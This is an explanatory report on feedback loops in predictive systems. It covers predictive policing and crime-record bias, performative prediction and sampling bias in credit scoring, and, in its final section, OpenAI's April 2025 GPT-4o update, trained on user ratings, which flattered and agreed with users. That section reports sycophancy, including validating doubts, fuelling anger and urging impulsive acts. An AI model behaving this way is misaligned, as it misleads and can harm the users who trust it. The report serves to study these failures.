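The first term, μᵣ, is the square's long-run background rate. The sum covers every earlier crime recorded in the square, at times tᵢ. A new crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a rate set by ω, much as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. Each shift, the squares with the highest forecasts become target areas. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes a large American force where every district had 24 target areas per shift, which officers were told to visit between calls.

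The formula does not account for how much time officers spent in a square. Five offences found there in fifty hours of patrol produce the same forecast as five found in five hours. Ensign and colleagues therefore point out that PredPol predicts where people will report or discover incidents, which may not be where most crime happens.

How much this matters depends on the offence. Wanting to claim on their insurance gives victims a reason to report a stolen car, so patrols have little effect on those records. Drug possession rarely has a victim who would call the police. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, warns that arrests are an especially poor measure of offences that officers discover through stop and search. Residents' reports have gaps too. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental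 Rights, cites a survey in which 25% of people who had not reported a burglary expected the police to do nothing about it.

### Drug offences in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug offences in Oakland, California, because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. They created a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents that matched the city's demographics, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

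By this estimate, drug users lived all over Oakland, roughly in proportion to its population. But West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records and counted how often it would have flagged each grid square in 2011. It mostly flagged squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all groups. The American Mathematical Society puts it at just over 15% for white residents, slightly higher than for the other groups.

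This disparity came from the existing records, since the simulated patrols had not yet added to them. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in each flagged square, and added the extra offences to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the flagged squares. Because the 20% increase was assumed, the run illustrates how a feedback loop could develop but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

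Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, at home or in social settings. She also argues that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. Both replies are reasonable, but the study's use of drug crime still limits what it shows about PredPol in practice. Patrols affect records of drug crime far more than records of burglary, so Oakland's drug data are close to a worst case for feedback.

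### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a model of one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and each ball represents a recorded crime. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. The probability that the officer finds a crime there equals the district's crime rate, and if the officer finds one, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

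Suppose the districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the next patrol has a two-in-three chance of going to A. That also makes the next find more likely to be in A. Over time the share of patrols going to A settles, but it can settle at any value. Ensign and colleagues cite a result that the final share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, about two runs in three end with between 39% and 61% of patrols in A.

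The system never detects that the districts are alike, because it gets no data from the district the officer doesn't visit. If past policing has left 80 red balls and 20 black ones, district A will on average keep getting 80% of patrols. If the officer instead picked a district at random each day, the records would come to show equal crime rates.

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. The officer is equally likely to draw any ball, but drawing a red ball adds another red one 10% of the time, while drawing a black ball adds another black one 11% of the time. The black balls therefore multiply slightly faster. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100%, whereas a split proportional to the crime rates would give it 11/21, or about 52%.

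This result describes the very long run. If each district starts with ten balls, A's count typically grows in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11. At that pace, B gets two thirds of patrols only after about 30,000 discovered crimes, which would take roughly 800 years with one patrol a day. Until then, early luck can easily outweigh the one-point difference in crime rates.

The process is much faster when the gap is larger and the system forgets old crimes. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. To model forgetting, they removed each ball with a 1% chance after every round. The first district's share of patrols approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days, while a split proportional to the incident rates would have given it 56.7%.

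### Counting discoveries by how often police look

To correct the records, Ensign and colleagues draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime. They record the crime only if the second ball has the other colour. If 90% of the balls are red, a crime found in A has a 10% chance of entering the records, and a crime found in B has a 90% chance. Over 1,000 days at that split, the average results would be:

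| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rate per visit | 10% | 11% |
| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes that the officer finds | 90 | 11 |
| Chance of recording each find | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes added to the records | 9 | 9.9 |

From the raw finds, A appears to have eight times as much crime as B. The corrected additions are in the ratio 10 to 11, which matches the true crime rates. The correction works for any split of patrols. If A gets a share p of them, the expected additions per day are p × 10% × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × 11% × p for B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so it cancels out of the ratio. As corrected records accumulate, the urn moves towards the true proportion, and so do the patrols.

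This method discards most of the data, including 81 of the 90 crimes found in A. Another method keeps every crime and divides each district's count by its share of patrols, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The 90 crimes in A then count as 100 and the 11 in B as 110, again a ratio of 10 to 11.

Ensign and colleagues also applied their correction to PredPol by filtering its input data, without changing the software. They simulated 300 one-year runs with the Oakland data. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the right proportion. With the filter, they were still noisy but varied around the right proportion.

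The correction accounts for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If officers in A stop twice as many people per visit and therefore find twice as many offences, the corrected records will still show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries per visit match the true crime rate, and acknowledge that their solution may fail otherwise. A force also needs to know where its officers went, and it can't correct the figures for a district they never visit because there are no discoveries there.

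### Adding residents' reports

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports provide information about both districts every day. Ensign and colleagues give discoveries a weight w_d and reports a weight w_r, which add up to 1. They assume that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. If λ* is A's true share of crime, its share of patrols settles at:

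x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

Here κ is the weighted sum of the two reporting rates divided by the weighted difference between the two discovery rates (B minus A). A large κ means that reports dominate, and x* is then close to λ*. The formula gives these results for B:

| Crime rates in A and B | Proportional share for B | Discoveries only | Reports have 10% of the weight | Reports have 50% of the weight |
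|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 62% | 54% |
| 10% and 30% | 75% | 100% | 95% | 82% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the complete takeover. An equal weight nearly removes the error when crime rates are similar, but considerable error remains when the rates differ a lot. Ensign and colleagues stress this because predictive policing is only useful if crime rates differ. They remove the remaining error by filtering the discoveries as before and giving reports from the unvisited district their full weight.

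These figures depend on equally complete reporting in both districts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation for Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports, with reporting rates taken from a survey. The models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate. The simulation had no patrols and therefore no feedback loop, so a system that uses only victims' reports can avoid the loop and still send officers to the wrong places.

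### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulations

FRA ran two sets of simulations with artificial crime data. It assumed that only a third of crimes enter police records, and that a police visit makes detection five times as likely. It held the true crime rates, the reporting rates and the ease of spotting crime fixed during each run, so only the allocation of patrols could change.

The first set had two districts. In one case, both had the same true crime rate, but the first started with 20% of patrols and the second with 80%. When the force allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80. When it used naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, the second district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Even from an equal start, naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one district. In ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times,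 after anywhere from 75 to more than 400 weeks. Logistic regression behaved similarly. As in Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors, allocating in proportion to past data preserved a skew, while a model that favoured the likelier answer amplified it.

Equal reporting rates in both districts made runaway loops less likely. But when residents of one district reported crime more than twice as often as those in the other, and true crime rates were nearly equal, most patrols could go to the district with less crime. If nobody reported crime, all patrols could end up where crime was easier to see, even if there was less of it.

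The second set of simulations used an earthquake model like PredPol's and sent most patrols to a fixed number of top-ranked areas. The city had 25 neighbourhoods with identical true crime rates, but the historical records showed 50% more crime in five of them than in the rest. After a simulated year, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the other 20. A loop formed even when the historical records were accurate, because the top areas kept getting most of the patrols. Patrolling only the top areas can therefore exaggerate real differences in crime.

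FRA found that correcting the historical data did little on its own. Regularisation, a mathematical penalty that keeps a model from making extreme predictions, had some success. FRA recommends combining it with higher reporting rates and the kind of filtering that Ensign and colleagues proposed.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why regularisation can help. In its basic setup, the average outcome for given inputs is α times a stable signal, which the model can't influence, plus β times the model's own prediction. With a regularisation penalty δ, repeated retraining converges if the size of β is less than 1 + δ, and the predictions settle at α/(1 + δ − β) times the stable signal. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge even when the model strongly influences its data.

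Residents' reports are the obvious candidate for a stable signal for a police force. But if one district reports half as much of its crime as another, retraining could converge on predictions that keep that distortion. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case continues to appear in the data, which may not be true of a district with no patrols and few reports.

### Evidence from real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target squares, chosen either by the PredPol algorithm or by a police analyst. A random draw decided which map they got, and they didn't know who or what had produced it.

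Across whole divisions, the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70), and neither did the total number of arrests. Inside the target squares, the algorithm's days had nearly twice as many arrests, but those squares also had more crime:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's squares | Arrests in algorithm's squares | Arrests per crime, analyst | Arrests per crime, algorithm |
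|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't cause a large, immediate change in whom the police arrested, but weaker evidence against a small change. Across the three divisions combined, Black people made up 49% of arrests in the analysts' squares and 56% in the algorithm's. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but there were fewer than 500 arrests in total. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, so it couldn't detect a bias that both had to the same degree. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether arrests in general were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

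The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The two methods alternated at random within the same divisions, so their effects on crime records were mixed. Any gradual distortion could have affected days under both methods and so not shown up in the comparison. The forecasts also relied mainly on crimes that victims report, so most of the extra arrests would not have entered the algorithm's data. Brantingham and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about systems of the same design, but they are more pessimistic about systems that use arrests or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

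Jabri studied PredPol in normal use in a jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the force added two types of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the target squares. The software kept calculating the old set but stopped showing it to officers, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to visit with similar squares that they were not shown. Serious property and violent crime was lower in the squares shown to officers, by about three crimes per 1,000 squares. Recorded traffic offences also appeared to increase.

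If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the records, the forecast for the patrolled square falls and officers move elsewhere. If patrols produce more traffic offences and those enter the data, the forecast rises and officers return. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a force includes in its data. The Oakland, urn and FRA simulations all leave out deterrence, so they probably exaggerate loops for crimes that patrols prevent.

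Jabri also found larger racial disparities in some arrests, which the Los Angeles trial had not. For serious violent crime, the disparity grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic offences, there were signs that arrests of Black people rose. The two studies are compatible because Jabri compared squares with and without instructions to patrol them, while the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing squares.

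Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops both with PredPol and with ordinary hotspot maps, an older method that shows where past crime was densest. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in average patrols in five. But its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the loop led to more police in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result, so the direction of the bias varies between cities and data sets.

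The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined real PredPol forecasts and found that the most heavily targeted parts of Los Angeles were poorer and more Latino than the city as a whole. This disparity matters to residents whatever its cause, but the forecasts alone can't show whether a feedback loop produced it, because unequal crime reporting and real differences in crime could produce the same pattern.

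Simulations can show that a loop is possible, which conditions strengthen it and whether a correction works when its assumptions hold. To measure a loop in a real police force, researchers would need to know how long officers spent in each area, which crimes the officers discovered themselves and how much crime nobody recorded. FRA notes that commercial secrecy and a lack of detailed crime data make such research difficult. Officers also use their own judgement about where to go, which can weaken a loop, or strengthen it if they trust the forecasts too much.

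### What became of the products

PredPol later changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and was negotiating to take over parts of the company. According to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023), which quotes a WIRED investigation, SoundThinking planned to move Geolitica's customers to its own "patrol management" product. SoundThinking's *SafetySmart Platform for Law Enforcement* lists a product called ResourceRouter as an "Interactive Patrol Solution". The risk of a feedback loop remains under a new name if the software still learns from crimes discovered by the patrols it directs.

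FRA reported in 2022 that police in Germany, Austria and Switzerland used Precobs, which predicts follow-up burglaries near recent ones. Dutch police used CAS nationwide, which divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* cites a West Midlands Police model of knife crime as an example of a deployed system in August 2026.

Some newer systems select people instead of places. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cited a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then tell local police which drivers to stop. If the results of these stops were used to improve the selection, the units would learn only about drivers they had already chosen. The EU AI Act's rules on crime prediction concern individuals rather than places. The Act also exempts sensitive operational police data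 from its monitoring duties.

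## Credit scoring when applicants respond to the model

A lender, like a police force, learns outcomes only for the people it selects. Applicants also want a particular result and can act to get it. For example, those who know that lenders check credit card balances can pay theirs down just before applying.

This harms the model unless those applicants have become safer borrowers. Suppose that 10% of applicants with low card balances default, compared with 30% of those with high balances. A lender has 100 applicants of each kind, and half of the high-balance group clear their cards before applying. If they borrowed the money from relatives, they may be as risky as before. If so, the low-balance group now has 150 members and 25 defaults, and its default rate rises from 10% to 17%, which is concept drift. But if clearing the cards lowered their risk to 10%, the larger group has 15 defaults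 and its rate stays at 10%. This is only input shift, and the model still works.

If a lender retrains after the harmful kind of change, its model will give low balances less weight. Fewer applicants then have a reason to clear their cards, so the data change again. Performative prediction is the study of where this process leads. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that such effects often appear as distribution shift, so a lender may detect drift without realising that its own model caused it.

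*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) considers gaming harder to fix than the loop in which high interest rates cause defaults. A lender can deal with that loop by predicting the risk of default at a given rate, but gaming breaks the correlations that the model learned from past borrowers.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the theory in 2020. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's settings, such as the weight it gives to each input. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of applicants and repayments that the lender would see after deploying a model with settings θ. If nobody reacts to the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

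Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or penalty for error, of model θ on a case z. There are two ways to define a good model:

- A model θ_PS is performatively stable if θ = θ_PS minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ_PS).
- A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if θ = θ_PO minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

A deployed model is stable if no other model would perform better on the data that the deployed model produced. Retraining stops at a stable model because the newest data give no reason to change it. An optimal model is the one that performs best when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce if deployed.

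A one-variable example shows how the two can differ. A lender chooses only its lending volume, θ. Easier credit attracts borrowers, so demand rises with volume, as y = 1 + 0.25θ. The loss is θ²/2 − yθ. The first term can represent costs that rise with the square of the volume, and the second income from lending, so a negative loss is a profit.

When the lender retrains, it treats the latest demand as fixed. For a fixed y, the loss is lowest at θ = y, so the lender sets each new volume equal to the demand it last observed. Starting from θ = 0, it sees a demand of 1 and chooses a volume of 1. Demand rises to 1.25, so it chooses 1.25, then 1.3125, and the volume approaches 4/3. At that volume demand is also 4/3, so retraining no longer changes the volume, and the loss is about −0.89.

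To find the best volume, the lender has to allow for its own effect on demand. Substituting the demand equation into the loss gives 0.25θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2, where the loss is −1. But this volume isn't stable. Demand at that volume is 1.5, and a lender that treats demand as fixed expects to lower its loss to −1.125 by cutting its volume to 1.5. Demand then falls to 1.375, and the loss is −0.94, which is worse than the −1 before the cut.

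The gap between the two solutions grows with the response of demand to each extra unit of lending:

| Response of demand | Volume where retraining settles | Loss there | Best volume | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.554 | 1.11 | −0.556 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | −0.89 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.40 | 1.67 | −1.39 | 5 | −2.5 |

A lender that settles for the stable volume gives up almost none of the possible profit if applicants respond weakly to the model, but nearly half if they respond strongly.

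Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an optimal model is also much harder to recognise than a stable one. A lender can check that a model is stable using only the data from that model's own deployment, but to check that it is optimal, the lender has to know how every other model would perform on the data that other model would produce. A lender at a volume of 4/3 cannot tell from its latest data that 2 would be better.

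A lender can get the missing information from earlier rounds. In the example, volumes of 0 and 1 produced demands of 1 and 1.25, so a lender that assumes a straight-line response can infer a slope of 0.25 and calculate the best volume directly. Hardt proves a related result for a broader class of models with a linear response, showing that after two rounds of retraining the developer can work out the strength of the feedback and move directly to the stable point. The calculation fails if outside conditions change between rounds. A recession, for instance, would look like part of the borrowers' response.

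### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The symbol ε (epsilon) is the population's sensitivity, which limits how far the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The theorem measures this shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.

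Gamma (γ) is the curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a small change in the data can't move that model far. Beta (β) is the most the slope of the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. It measures how strongly the data affect the model, and is unrelated to the β in Hardt's formula for feedback strength.

The proof bounds how much a change in the model can affect the next retrained model. If the model changes by d, the data shift by at most εd. The slope of the loss then changes by at most βεd, and the best model moves by at most βεd/γ. When βε/γ is less than 1, each change is smaller than the one before, and the model converges. The theorem also requires the loss to have curvature of at least γ everywhere, a property called strong convexity.

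In the lending example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25. Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance to 4/3 to a quarter of its previous value, from 1.33 to 0.33 and then 0.08. If demand rose by 1.2 for each unit of lending, ε would exceed the limit of 1. Starting from 0, retraining would then produce 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and the values would keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theorem with about 18,000 credit records from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. About half came from borrowers who had serious difficulty making repayments. The simulated bank used logistic regression with a regularisation penalty, which increases γ. Applicants could change three features, including their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age.

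Each applicant weighed a better score against a penalty that rose with the square of the change to these features. The best response was to shift each changeable feature by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. The changes did not affect whether people repaid, so all of them were gaming. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low, but failed to settle when it was high.

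Later simulations tested other ways of training on credit data. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapted the same code and drew new values at random for the features that applicants could manipulate. The same person could then appear with different values but the same repayment outcome, which should teach a model to rely on features that people can't manipulate. This makes the model harder to game but discards information if some applicants really improve their finances.

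Combining data from several rounds can also steady the process. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), wider windows of past data reduced the swings in a credit model's loss, averaged over 500 runs. But the loss was sometimes higher during the process, and all the methods ended at about the same stable point, so using more past data did not lead to a better final model.

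*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) tests a method that anticipates applicants' response to the model instead of retraining after it. On a set of credit records, the method did about as well as ordinary training when the simulated effects were small, and better as they grew. A real lender could get this advantage only if it had a good estimate of how applicants would respond.

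### Outside changes and strong feedback

In Lee and Zrnic's model of partially performative prediction, only some of the data respond to the lender. If w is the share that doesn't respond, and P_t is the distribution of that share in round t, the lender meets

D_t(θ) = (1 − w) × D(θ) + w × P_t

The condition for tracking the stable point then becomes ε < γ/((1 − w)β). If w varies over time, the condition uses its smallest value. A larger unresponsive share weakens the feedback loop, so retraining can track the stable point in a more sensitive population.

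Suppose that half of the lender's customers respond with the strong slope of 1.2, while the other half have a constant demand of 1. Average demand is then 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining settles at a volume of 2.5 instead of growing without limit. But if the second half's demand jumps between 0.5 and 1.5, the stable volume jumps between about 1.9 and 3.1, and the lender keeps adjusting to conditions that have already changed.

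Lee and Zrnic found both effects in a simulation based on 30,000 credit card customers. They fitted a statistical distribution to a sample of the records and let one group of applicants adjust their features to improve their scores, while a second group ignored the model. Retraining tracked the stable point best when the second group's share shrank quickly if that group's characteristics changed at random every round, but a larger share was better if they stayed fixed. A lender therefore can't tell how well retraining will work just from the share of its customers who ignore the model.

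Their measure compares the lender's loss with that of a stable model, which may itself be far from optimal. They analyse methods that aim to get closer to the optimum by deploying slightly different models and comparing the results. One version splits the population in half and gives each half its own model. A lender using it could offer different terms to similar applicants to see how they respond.

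Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* deals with feedback too strong for the 2020 theorem to cover. In lending, the stable signal might be a borrower's underlying ability to repay, which the model can't influence. Hardt proves that if the developer rescales the model to a fixed size after every round, retraining can recover the direction of this signal however strong the positive feedback is. The direction is enough to rank applicants correctly, but not to calculate their probabilities of default.

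Convergence can be slow. If the model's own influence is nine times as strong as the signal, the proof guarantees only that the error, measured by an angle, shrinks by about a tenth per round. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth of its original size takes 22 rounds, or 22 years for a lender that waits a year for repayment data before each round.

A correct ranking is enough for a lender that approves the safest 30% of applicants, but not for one that sets interest rates by predicted risk. The ranking can also be wrong if predictions affect some people's risk more than others', which Hardt's equations allow. Suppose borrower A has a 12% risk of default at any interest rate. Borrower B's risk is 10% plus 0.4 times the predicted risk, because a higher prediction brings a higher interest rate, which B can barely afford.

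If the model predicts a 10% default risk for B, the actual risk becomes 14%. The next model predicts 14%, which raises the actual risk to 15.6%, and with further retraining both settle at 16.7%. B now ranks as riskier than A, although B would be the safer borrower without the lender's pricing. The final model would pass a calibration check because 16.7% of borrowers like B do default, even though the higher interest rates caused 6.7 percentage points of that risk.

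### How real lending differs from the theory

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that, in the basic theory, the population responds to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. Real applicants have credit histories that earlier decisions helped to create, and they may take years to learn what lenders reward. Extensions of the theory allow for the effects of earlier models, but the 2020 theorem doesn't.

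Late labels cause another mismatch with the theorem, which assumes that each round of retraining uses data produced by the current model. If loans run for three years and the lender replaces its model annually, its newest complete outcomes come from loans approved three years ago by a model it has since replaced. Using early missed payments as labels shortens the delay but leaves out borrowers who start missing payments later.

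The theorem's mathematical conditions are also hard to meet. Many lenders use boosted trees, which don't have the smoothly curved loss that the theorem requires. A strict approval threshold can also make applicants' behaviour change suddenly, because a small move in the threshold may give many of them a new reason to act. Lee and Zrnic describe their own assumptions as still fairly restrictive. Retraining may still settle when the conditions aren't met, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

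Even where the conditions hold, a lender has to know ε to apply the theorem. The value of ε depends on what applicants know about the model, how easily they can change their features and how much they want the loan. The credit experiments by Perdomo and colleagues, by Lee and Zrnic, and in the three papers on other training methods all use real records but simulate people's reactions. They test how an algorithm performs under an assumed response, so they can't provide a value of ε for real borrowers.

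The theory assumes that retraining uses outcomes from all of D(θ), but a lender has repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approved. This may be the theory's most important simplification for lenders.

### Repayment data from approved loans only

This is the selective labels problem, which credit researchers usually call sampling bias. It would exist even if no applicant reacted to the model. The lender gets no data that could correct its view of the people it rejects, just as police in the urn model get no data from a district they don't visit.

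*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence on the size of this bias, using data from Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. In this group, 66% of borrowers fell at least three consecutive months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

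Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random group is representative of those applicants, these figures imply that between 73% and 84% of the people it rejected would have fallen behind on payments. The model therefore correctly scored them as riskier on average. But between about one in six and one in four would have repaid, and the lender could never have identified them from its ordinary records.

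Selective labels also distort testing. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on approved applicants predicted that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the rate among new applicants was 21%. In the EU, such an error matters for compliance as well as profit, because the AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

Retraining did not remove the problem. In each of 500 rounds, the simulated lender scored new applicants, approved some and added their outcomes to its data. Its model improved as the data grew, but remained worse than one trained on the outcomes of all applicants. On average, the share of bad loans among those it approved was six percentage points higher.

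### Reject inference

Reject inference means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so that the lender can include them in training. The method depends on why their repayment labels are missing. The easier case is when the recorded features fully explain who got a loan, as when one documented model makes every decision. Accepted and rejected applicants with the same features then have the same chance of repaying. Statisticians call the labels in this case missing at random, although the lending decisions aren't random.

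The harder case is when approval also depends on something that isn't in the data. Suppose a loan officer rejects people with court judgments for debt, but the model has no field for such judgments. Accepted applicants are then safer than rejected ones with identical records, so a model that learns only from accepted applicants will underestimate the risk of the rejected ones. A lender usually can't tell from its data which case it is in.

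Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with several methods and tested them on Monedo's random loans. The last column averages the share of bad loans that each model would have approved at acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Leaves them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All bad | Assumes that none would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
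| Hard cutoff | Labels them with a model trained on accepted applicants | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | Assigns defaults by score band, usually at a higher rate than for accepted applicants | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the wider population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Models the approval decision as well as repayment | 0.803 | 23.8% |
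| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only a selected group of them | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Assuming every rejected applicant would have defaulted did far more harm than leaving them out. Most of the other methods made little difference. Reweighting can't create information about the kinds of applicants a lender never accepts. The hard cutoff can copy the old model's mistakes into the new training data. Parceling works in the harder case only if the lender correctly guesses how much riskier the rejected applicants are.

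The Heckman model is designed to account for unrecorded reasons for approvals, but in the simulations it did badly when the old model was accurate and made most of the decisions. It outperformed bias-aware self-learning only when staff overrode more than a fifth of decisions. Bias-aware self-learning gave the best results here, partly because it labelled fewer people, and errors in guessed labels can outweigh the benefit of a more representative sample. Kozodoi and colleagues, who developed the self-learning method themselves, still describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

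They found that correcting how the model is tested helped more than correcting the training data. Their method uses an existing credit score as each rejected applicant's probability of default. It randomly labels each of these applicants as defaulting or repaying according to that probability, calculates the new model's accuracy on accepted and rejected applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. AUC estimates from accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for this method.

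In the simulations, using old scores to test a new model gave better estimates than ignoring rejected applicants, even when the scores were very noisy, though badly mistaken scores did make the estimates worse. For an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better testing raises profit by about $29 per loan and better training by about $3. These amounts rely on loan terms from US statistics and default rates from one company's small loans in Spain, so they may not apply to mortgages or to banks with safer customers.

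Both corrections require lenders to keep data about people they turned down. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy and consumer protection questions. Lenders use these applicants' personal data in their next model even though the applicants received no loan.

### Random approvals

If a lender approves some applicants at random, it can observe whether they repay instead of guessing their labels. Because chance decides who gets these loans, unrecorded reasons for approval can't distort the result. The lender needs to approve only a sample. If it rejects 7,000 applicants by score and then approves 140 of them at random, each of the 140 can represent 50 people in training and testing. If 112 of them default, the estimated default rate for the rejected group is 80%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. This is precise enough to check an overall rate, but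 not to compare many small groups of applicants.

Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normally approved ones. On the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, with 17% interest, each extra bad loan would cost the lender about $220, or roughly $117,000 in total. Defaults hurt borrowers too. About 1,300 people in the random group fell at least three months behind, and many of them would not have got the loan under the normal rules. Other borrowers in the group got credit that the model would have wrongly denied them.

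In one respect, random approvals are less troubling than withholding hospital alerts, because some of the applicants selected clearly benefit. A lender can also limit the harm by keeping the loans small or excluding applicants with the highest predicted risk, but then it learns nothing about large loans or the people it excluded. Few lenders have shared data from random approvals. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, only a few earlier studies, by Banasik and co-authors, had a similar sample, and most research on reject inference tested its methods only on accepted applicants.

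Approving some applicants at random shows a lender how people repay under the current model and its interest rates. To learn how applicants would react to a different model, the lender would have to vary the model itself, as Lee and Zrnic's methods for finding the optimum do.

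## The GPT-4o update trained on users' ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI can get these ratings within seconds of an answer, but they record only whether the user liked it, and people often like to hear that they are right. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. AI researchers call such flattery and agreement sycophancy.

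### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with a timeline and more technical detail.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

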